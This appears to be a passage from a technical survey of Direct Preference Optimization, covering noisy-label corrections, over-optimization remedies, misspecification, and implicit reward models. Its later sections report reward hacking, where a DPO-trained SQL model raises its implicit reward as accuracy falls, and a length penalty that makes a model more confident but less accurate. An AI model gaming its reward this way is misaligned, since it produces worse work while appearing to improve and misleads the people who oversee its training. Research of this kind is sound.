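With ε = 0.1, each label counts as nine tenths of a vote for the recorded winner and one tenth for the loser, so no pair is unanimous. This is *label smoothing*, and DPO with it is called conservative DPO. The gradient in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) implies that each update is scaled by σ(−g) − ε, where g is the reward gap. This factor starts at 0.4 and falls to zero when g = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At larger gaps it is negative, and the update narrows the gap.

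With a finite reward gap, β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Suppose the gap is 2.2 and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The best policy then gives the winner 90% of the time with β = 1 and 55% with β = 10. When β is small, a limit on the gap limits the policy only very loosely. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the winner's odds by about 3.5 billion.

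Smoothing also distorts gaps that were already finite. A vote of 73 to 27 becomes roughly 68 to 32, so the fitted gap drops from 1 to 0.77. Nor does smoothing limit how much probability the policy gives to unseen responses. In the example with W, L and U, the policies (72%, 8%, 20%) and (0.9%, 0.1%, 99%) both have a gap of 2.2 and therefore reach the lowest possible smoothed loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a related failure in a toy problem with 100 possible actions. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately but made a low-reward action the most likely, while ordinary DPO put probability on high-reward actions.

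Choosing ε requires an estimate of how noisy the labels are. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise levels of 20% to 40% across a range of settings, for both human and AI annotators, and reports that a 10% rise in noise may cut DPO's win rate by 30%. "Noise" here includes ambiguous preferences, so some of it is honest disagreement. At ε = 0.25, the maximum reward gap falls to 1.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing gives biased results even if ε is exactly right. They propose a loss that takes (1 − ε) times the DPO loss for the recorded label, subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, it was more robust to noise than both DPO and conservative DPO.

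This correction makes the divergence worse. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 5, the factor on the update is 0.13, compared with 0.007 for DPO, and it does not approach zero as the gap grows. If a tenth of labels are flipped at random, even a response that always wins should win only 90% of the recorded comparisons. The correction therefore converts a recorded win rate of 100% into a "true" win rate of 112.5%, which no gap can match. The correction works on average over many labels, but the divergence comes from having few labels per pair.

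Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on their method's error, for data with good coverage and a simplified class of policies. Random flips at rate ε multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, a flip rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as much data, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as much.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find a similar dependence for ordinary DPO. They study early training, before the loss has fallen far, so their analysis doesn't depend on where endless training would lead. They prove that if the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of examples well, DPO ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even at fairly high noise. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy also held up longer on the better-separated of two datasets. Early stopping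 can therefore give reliable rankings from noisy labels. But their measure counts only which response has the higher implicit reward, so these results don't show whether the gaps are the right size.

### Bounded gaps and pessimism

More recent remedies address a broader problem, *over-optimization*, in which a model's answers get worse while its training objective keeps improving. One cause is reward gaps that grow without limit. Another is that the fitted reward is unreliable for responses the data barely cover, and the policy moves toward those whose reward is too high. Most of the new methods are therefore *pessimistic*, meaning that they give less credit to a response when there is little evidence for it.

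Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 22,000 times. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty on the average of the ratio π/π_ref itself, which reduces the limit to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 times. The change to DPO's code is small. The implicit reward becomes

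β [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)],

and the loss ignores any part of a gap beyond 2R. This clipping is what deals with unanimous pairs, because once the gap reaches 2R, widening it further no longer lowers the loss.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose usual responses the data cover well. DPO's guarantees depend instead on whichever policy the data cover worst, among all those the network could express. The proof for χPO assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee for realistic networks. They include Fisch and colleagues' work in this approach.

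Developers often break the last of those assumptions by training on responses from other companies' models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO, a method that doesn't need this assumption. PEPO divides the comparisons among several copies of the model and trains each copy with a modified DPO loss, which in theory keeps every implicit reward gap within 2R. To answer a prompt, it favors responses that have a reasonable probability under all the copies.

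In the PEPO experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't pick the best version, which weakens the case for early stopping as a cure. PEPO's win rate leveled off instead, given enough copies. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76% of the time with a Llama model and 87% with a Mistral model, while χPO won 71% and 83%. PEPO generates answers more slowly, since several copies must score each one. Its theoretical guarantee covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and the data it requires grow with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for a language model, so the experiments are a better reason than the theory to take PEPO seriously.

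Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, estimate the uncertainty from the data. They train a first policy with DPO, then use a separate set of labeled pairs to measure how reliable its predictions are. They use this measurement to derive a range of plausible reward gaps for each new pair, and train the final policy against the worst case in that range. For pairs of responses, the result resembles selective label smoothing. If the first policy's predictions are reliable enough to rule out one outcome with confidence, the best gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the ratio of two error rates that the developer chooses. Rates of 2% and 20% give the familiar cap of 2.2. If neither outcome can be ruled out, the best gap is zero.

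The method comes with upper and lower bounds on its error. The lower bound shows that a bias can remain however many unlabeled pairs the final stage uses, as we would expect with a fixed cap on the gaps. So far, the method's benefit is slightly better-calibrated uncertainty. With Qwen3-8B, it narrowed the set of plausible rankings by 2.8% compared with DPO, but the two were practically equal at predicting which response people preferred (66.6% and 66.5%).

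### The number that training fits

Divergence bears on the second of the three questions, whether training fits one number per response. The reward gap diverges only because DPO does fit such scores, even though an infinite reward is not a usable number. DPO turns the difference between two scores into a predicted win rate, and a predicted rate of 100% requires an infinite difference. A method that only recorded which response won would not push anything to infinity.

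The answer therefore remains yes, although the number means less than the Bradley–Terry model suggests. For a pair with one label, stopping training at a reward gap of 3 implies that the winner would be preferred 95% of the time, while stopping at 5 implies 99.3%. The label gives no basis for choosing between these predictions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO's objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. When the labels don't disagree, the size of the gap comes from similar pairs in the data, the training settings, or a cap the developer has chosen.

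## When the model cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. Such a table can express any reward, as Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states. A language model instead computes all its probabilities from one shared set of parameters, and even billions of parameters are far fewer than the possible responses to a single prompt. Making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, and the developer can't choose those changes freely. The network can therefore produce only some log-ratios log(π/π_ref), and so only some implicit rewards.

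A statistical model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that DPO is misspecified in this sense even when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### The closest reward within reach

Let p*(y, y') be the true probability that y beats y', and n(y, y') the number of times the data compare them. According to Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues, DPO with unlimited data picks, from all the implicit rewards r that the network can express, the one that minimizes

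Σ n(y, y') · KL(p*(y, y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y'))).

This is a *projection* of the true reward onto the expressible ones. If the network can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some predicted win rates must be wrong, and the counts determine which ones. DPO will fit the frequently compared pairs well by fitting the rest less accurately.

Pukdee and colleagues' result for Bradley–Terry rewards has the same form, but in their case the errors arose because no scores fitted people's choices. Here a scalar reward does fit the choices perfectly, but the network can't express it.

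### An example in which DPO lowers the reward

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and a policy with a single parameter, θ. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, while C's probability stays close to one third.

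The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by βθ and that of B by 2βθ. The true gaps are 1 and −1, so fitting the comparison of A with C requires a positive θ, while fitting that of A with B requires a negative one. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 0.1 when β = 10. The policy has correctly learned that A is better than C, but it could only raise the probability of A by lowering that of B, the best response.

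In two-stage RLHF, a reward model that can give each response its own score recovers the true gaps regardless of the counts. The second step then optimizes θ. For small θ, the expected reward changes by about −θ/3 and the KL penalty is about βθ²/3, so the best θ is −1/(2β), or −0.05.

| Method, with β = 10 | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
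| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–C | 0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | −0.04 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
| Two-stage RLHF | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

The differences are small because β = 10 keeps every policy near the reference. A policy free to set all three probabilities would reach only 2.07.

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the expected reward below the reference policy's, however limited the policy. The reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty, so the best policy's expected reward minus its penalty must be at least as high as the reference policy's expected reward. Since the penalty is never negative, the best policy's expected reward must be at least that high too. DPO doesn't have this guarantee, because its loss measures predicted win rates, not the policy's expected reward.

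DPO moves θ the wrong way once A and C have been compared about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. When Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of A and C and 5 of each other pair, the expected reward fell from 2 to about 1.9. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it rose to 2.17. Their figures correspond to β = 1. More data in the same unequal proportions would not fix the error, which remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

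### AuxDPO: an extra number for each response

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ(y) to each response's implicit reward:

loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) + δ(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − δ(y_l)).

If δ could take any value, it could fit the comparisons by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

The left side is the direction in which RLHF would first move the policy if δ were the reward. Setting it to zero restricts δ to parts of the reward that would not produce this initial movement.

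In the example, θ can only make A or B more likely at the expense of the other, so the condition forces δ to be the same for both. Training can now match the true gaps exactly, with δ = 1.5 for A and B, δ = 0 for C, and βθ = −0.5. The totals for A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. With β = 10, θ is −0.05, as for RLHF, and the number of comparisons of each pair no longer matters. Proposition 9 extends this result to other policies, with an error that becomes small when β is large.

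The version for language models is much further from the proof. It has one δ for each response in the training data, while the condition amounts to one equation per parameter. With billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs, there are far more equations than unknowns. In general only δ = 0 satisfies them all, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the condition with a penalty on each batch and adding a small incentive to keep δ away from zero. They also cap the size of each δ at 1.

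By the same count, a large model is probably rarely misspecified on its own training pairs. With more parameters than training responses, it can usually match any set of reward gaps between those responses, at least for small changes to the policy. The restriction then affects the rewards that the fitted model implies for all other responses.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, using two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,900 prompts with better and worse responses. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 exam questions, which they turned into pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In one setting they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks. They counted how often the model favored the better response.

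AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations, and identity preference optimization (covered in a later section) beat AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was largest on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO changed the three models' accuracy by +14%, +14% and −8% relative to the untrained model, and AuxDPO by +32%, +43% and +18%. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write its own answers to MMLU-Pro, it got 25.4% right before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it got 46.6% and 52.0%.

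These are large gains, but the tests included no RLHF runs, so we don't know whether AuxDPO came closer to RLHF's policy. The extra numbers could also help in another way, such as by absorbing some of the noise in the labels. The best evidence for the misspecification account is an experiment in which Gopalan and colleagues trained only part of the network. AuxDPO's advantage was marked when they trained just the last layer or a small add-on to it, as we would expect if DPO does worse because the model can express too few rewards.

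### A reward model has limits too

RLHF did well in the example because its reward model could express the true reward. But a reward model is also a network, and it may be less expressive than the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed both cases. They assumed Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judged each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

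| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the best policy** | Both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

In the lower left cell, RLHF finds the best policy that the network can express, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does strictly worse. Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons on the policy's own responses during training, still does worse than RLHF in that case. In the upper right cell, RLHF optimizes a distorted reward, while DPO can still reach the best policy. If both networks are too limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

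It is hard to tell which cell describes a real system. OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests the upper right. But judging an answer may be easier than writing one. If so, the true reward could be simpler than the policy that maximizes it, which suggests the lower left. No theorem here settles whether DPO or RLHF is better in general.

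### How much data each route needs

An early comparison, by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, asked how quickly each method improves with more data. They studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of a response, and the logarithm of the policy's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, the part of the error that comes from limited data is roughly

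√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

At a fixed β, four times as much data halves RLHF's error and quarters DPO's, so DPO's error eventually becomes the smaller one. But β also determines how much reward is lost to the KL penalty, so a developer would want to lower it as data accumulate. Nika and colleagues find that the best β for DPO is proportional to √(d_P/n), where d_P is the number of policy features and n is the number of comparisons. This makes DPO's error proportional to √(d_P/n) too, so the comparison with RLHF then depends on the number of features each method uses. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the formulas give errors of 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO would need 100 times as much data to reach 0.01.

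Their guarantee for DPO also assumes that the policy's features can express every reward that the reward features can. Unless some features are redundant, d_P is then at least as large as d_R, so DPO can't have the advantage in this respect. DPO does have an advantage when the true reward lies outside the reward model's class. RLHF then keeps a constant error that more data can't remove, whereas DPO's extra error shrinks if the developer lowers β as the data grow. This agrees with the upper right cell of the table.

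Shi and colleagues found a further advantage for RLHF when only k of d possible features affect the reward. A method that looks for these *sparse* rewards can reduce the estimation error to about k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the errors differ by a factor of about 100, again ignoring constants. Rewriting the reward as a policy can hide that most features are irrelevant. However, the faster rate requires fitting the reward model with a search for a few relevant features, which the standard reward-model loss does not include.

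*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, October 2026) drops the assumption that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. It bounds how far DPO's loss can exceed the lowest loss of any predictor, with separate terms for limited network capacity, limited data and preferences that no scalar reward fits. The last term uses *triangle-curl*, which is calculated from the log-odds that response A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds sum to zero because the score differences cancel. In the opening section's example, where A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 60%, the sum is about 1.6. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples of responses.

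A larger network reduces only the capacity term. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, if win rates stay away from 0% and 100% and the scores are bounded, nonzero triangle-curl leaves some excess loss at any network size.

Wills and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the capacity term shrinks toward zero as networks grow, which might eventually resolve Gopalan and colleagues' problem, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. If 100 numbers describe a prompt and response, halving the term can take a network whose depth times width is about 33 million times larger, even for the smoothest rewards that the theorem covers. Real networks may do far better than this worst-case bound. Wills and colleagues also define each policy by a score network and an exact value of Z, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how large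 a language model must be.

### Ranking the training pairs

A model trained with DPO can still favor the loser in some of its own training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the winner more probability than the loser. This measure tests π itself, and the next section covers how well the implicit reward ranks new responses. Among 1,000 of Pythia's training pairs that they examined in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of those the reference policy ranked wrongly when the validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the lead on pairs that were already right.

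Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss at which a ranking flips, which is −log σ(βc) if the loser starts out e^c times as likely as the winner. With β = 0.1 and c = 30, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.05. The average loss over many pairs can fall a great deal while the loss on difficult pairs stays above the level needed to flip their rankings.

Response length explains only part of the low ranking accuracy. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised Zephyr 7B's accuracy on test pairs from 42% to 54%. The same change raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, from 40% to 53%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

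Low ranking accuracy is weak evidence that the network can't express the right reward. In Chen and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially with much longer training, well after the validation loss had begun to rise. The network could evidently express many of those rankings, but training normally stops before it learns them. The reference policy's preferences are the more likely cause of the low accuracy.

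Yang and colleagues tracked this process in their 2026 runs, which started from weakened reference policies, by measuring the share of training pairs in which the winner had gained on the loser but was still less likely. That share rose early under DPO, and many pairs stayed in this state, while it dropped quickly under their own method.

The two groups disagree about how many pairs a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. Chen and colleagues put it at 90% or more for Zephyr, while Yang and colleagues' figure of 45.5% ranked incorrectly implies about 55% correct for their model. The groups use different models and data, and they also assume different reward gaps. Yang and colleagues' average gap is 0.02, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.5%, or almost no preference. Chen and colleagues treat unanimous votes as nearly certain preferences, although a handful of raters can agree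 by chance. Yang and colleagues' ideal accuracy is therefore probably too low, and Chen and colleagues' is probably too high.

Higher ranking accuracy isn't always better, either. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge Pythia's answers during training. At first, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together, but as the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

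### A narrower choice of scalars

With a limited network, DPO still learns a scalar reward, but only one that the network can express. In the three-response example, DPO fitted one number to each response, and those numbers had to follow the pattern (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to an added constant. The true rewards don't fit that pattern for any θ.

This changes the answer to the third question, about guarantees. Recovering people's true win rates now requires that a scalar reward produces their choices and that the network can express that reward. The match with RLHF needs an extra condition, because Azar and colleagues' proof compares the two methods over all possible policies.

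AuxDPO trains no separate reward model, but it stores an extra number, δ, for each training response. It fits the score r̂ + δ, where r̂ is the reward computed from the policy, so each response still has one scalar score. AuxDPO's guarantee assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

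## Using a DPO-trained model to score answers

After DPO training, a developer can use the trained policy and the reference policy to compute the implicit reward of any response, including text that neither model wrote. This score can be used like an ordinary reward model's, for example to pick the best of several answers. Its accuracy on such tasks shows how well DPO has fitted a scalar reward.

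### Computing the score

To score a response, the developer runs both models over the prompt and the response, and records the probability that each gives to every token in light of the text before it. A response's probability is the product of these token probabilities, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token:

r̂(x, y) = β Σ log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it.

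Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the responses are "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", each word is one token, and β = 1. The reference model and the DPO-trained model assign the same probabilities to the words "It is". At the third word, DPO has raised the probability of "Canberra" from 40% to 80% and lowered that of "Sydney" from 50% to 10%. The responses therefore score 0.69 and −1.61, and the gap of 2.3 corresponds to a predicted 91% chance that "It is Canberra" is preferred.

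The training comparisons cover complete responses, so they constrain only the totals and don't justify reading each term as a grade for its token. Adding 2 to the score of "is" and subtracting 2 from whatever word follows would leave both totals unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such shifts cancel over a whole response, except for an amount that depends only on the prompt. A policy still gives one particular split of the total among the tokens, because its next-token probabilities must sum to 1 at every position.

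Token scores can be badly wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, mapped these scores for a model that translates questions into SQL database queries. In one query that would not run, an incorrect token had an exceptionally high score, although it never appeared in the training data.

### Two kinds of reward model from the same data

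In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. A language model converts the text it has read into a list of numbers, the *hidden representation*, and computes next-token probabilities from it. The explicit models multiplied the representation of the whole response by a learned list of weights to get a reward. The implicit models used β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Both used the same training pairs and Bradley–Terry loss.

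The main runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and both kinds of model learned to rank over 99% of them correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on other pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
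| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Three random seeds for each language model gave 18 matched comparisons per test. The explicit model did better in all 18 on both the new UltraFeedback pairs and the paraphrases. On code, the implicit model did better in 13 and tied in the other 5. Each test had only 200 pairs, so a three-point difference, as in French, could be chance, but the ten-point differences are too large and consistent to be chance.

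Razin and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The explicit and implicit models both ranked 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. On its code pairs, the implicit models again did better, scoring 74.0% to the explicit models' 60.4%.

The implicit models did better on RewardBench mathematics after training on general chat than after training on mathematics, while the explicit models did better after training on mathematics. Some of these scores may therefore reflect the style of the solutions more than their correctness. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on unfamiliar subjects.

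The misspecification described in the last section can't easily explain the gap on chat, because the implicit models fitted their training pairs almost perfectly. The two kinds of model differ in how they generalize to new text.

### Why wording matters more to the implicit model

Razin and colleagues base their explanation on how a training step affects responses outside the training data. Suppose a model can answer only "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", and the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%. The training data labels "yes" as preferred to "no". The model computes one number per word and converts these numbers into probabilities. If only the last layer is trainable, DPO raises the number for "yes", lowers the number for "no", and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the result when "yes" goes up by 1 and "no" goes down by 1, with β = 1.

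| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 25% | 53.4% | 0.76 |
| sure | 25% | 19.7% | −0.24 |
| no | 25% | 7.2% | −1.24 |
| nope | 25% | 19.7% | −0.24 |

"Sure" and "nope" have the same score, and more training on the same pair will never separate them. "Sure" has lost probability to "yes", although the two mean the same thing. An explicit reward model, by contrast, applies one list of weights to the representation of every answer. If "sure" and "yes" have similar representations, as words with similar meanings usually do, a training step that raises the reward of "yes" also raises that of "sure".

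Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organized. With longer responses, a training step can lower the implicit reward of a text similar to the winner, particularly if that text uses different words in places where the winner's words would also fit.

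Real training changes the representations too, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training every parameter. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Winning answers agreed, in stock phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and losing answers disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these phrases perfectly, even on new prompts. On rewordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, ranking almost every pair backwards. This is an extreme case because the training data contained only eight different answers. The 58% on paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs is a better guide to ordinary data.

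Two other differences between the models mattered little. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap remained when the implicit model's score left out π_ref, and when the explicit model averaged the representations of all the response's tokens. Razin and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether an answer was good and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This method handled paraphrases about as well as the explicit models did, so the weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own words.

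### Recognizing an answer without being able to write it

Earlier work had suggested another reason for the gap. DPO raises a response's score by making the response more likely, so an implicit model might have to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them. It would then do worse on tasks where writing an answer is harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO-trained model can rank answers correctly and still rarely generate a correct one. It can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its probability of answering correctly is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The factor is about 22,000, so the trained model may still succeed only once in 45 million attempts.

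They tested this on *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large network. They trained models based on Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%, a difference of two or three networks. Given one attempt per network to write a route themselves, the implicit models never produced a valid one.

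A single attempt per network can't rule out a low success rate at finding routes, but these models were clearly far better at checking routes than at finding them. The result concerns only scoring, and Razin and colleagues note that the difficulty of writing answers could still explain why a policy trained with DPO does worse than one trained with RLHF.

### Matching the answer to the request

A scorer also has to judge whether an answer suits the person asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in a set cover the same subject in different styles, and each is paired with a prompt for which it should be the best choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers calls for a chatty one.

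Zhou and Li report how often a model scores the intended response above one alternative, and how often it scores that response highest of the four. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first measure and 25% on the second.

| Model | Kind of reward | One alternative | First of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
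| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The two Tülu models share an underlying model, and the explicit one is clearly better. Their training data may differ, though, so this comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues'. RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, which shows that using a separate reward model doesn't guarantee a good score. The test also covers a narrow skill. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the "right" answer is the one whose style fits, so the percentages don't measure general quality.

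Zhou and Li also scored responses with the log-probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without subtracting those of a reference model and with less weight on later tokens. This method preferred the intended response 61.3% of the time, more often than the Tülu DPO model did. An ordinary language model already tends to give more probability to a style that suits the request, and subtracting the reference policy's log-probability may remove this information unless DPO training has strengthened it. This explanation is only a guess, because the two scores come from different models.

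### Choosing training data

The implicit reward can also help developers choose which comparisons to train on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference policy to score both responses in every pair. They kept the 10% of pairs in which the preferred response outscored the rejected one by the least, then trained other models on them. They chose these pairs because DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs with small gaps.

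A Tülu model trained with DPO on the selected tenth of the pairs beat one trained on the full dataset on seven of eight AlpacaEval 2 scores across four datasets. On the Skywork dataset, the length-corrected win rate was 20.6% with the selected pairs and 18.1% with all of them. But a random tenth reached 19.6%, so most of that gain came from using less data. Across the eight scores, selection beat random choice by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

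Explicit reward models trained on the selected tenth of the data had higher overall RewardBench scores than those trained on a random tenth for all four datasets, but they beat those trained on the full dataset for only one. The implicit reward is evidently useful for choosing data, but a developer who has the resources to train a reward model on the full dataset should usually do so.

The method may work for a different reason than the one Qi and colleagues give. They rank pairs by the signed gap, so a pair on which the scoring model disagrees with the label has a smaller gap than a near-tie. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. This is quite likely, since Razin and colleagues' implicit models got about 35% of new chat pairs wrong. Training on these pairs would then help because the labels correct the scoring model's mistakes,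 but it could do harm where the labels are wrong.

### Scoring a model's own answers

The average implicit reward of a model's own answers can be a misleading measure of its progress during training. Liu and colleagues tracked this average while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on SQL queries, which they could check by running them. The average kept rising after the model's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. By the end of training, 19.6% of the model's queries would not run, up from 2.0% before.

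They call this *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The rising score has a simpler explanation. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over a policy's own responses is, by definition, β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. This divergence is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, whether the answers get better or worse. The falling accuracy is evidence of a problem, but the rising score adds little to that evidence.

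When the training data included step-by-step reasoning before each query, accuracy improved and the average score leveled off, which by the same definition means the policy had largely stopped moving away from the reference. The implicit reward also distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones more accurately in a separate set of pairs. This test is more informative because it compares the scores with known answers.

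### Correcting a bias in the score

Reward models often favor long answers, and subtracting a penalty for length is an obvious remedy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can replace one bias with another, which they call *reward bias substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and length penalties of different sizes. From no penalty to the largest one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused this change, since training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

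A correction can also look successful only because of how people measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five explicit reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter ones. Only the comparison within each prompt matters, because differences between prompts don't affect the best policy.

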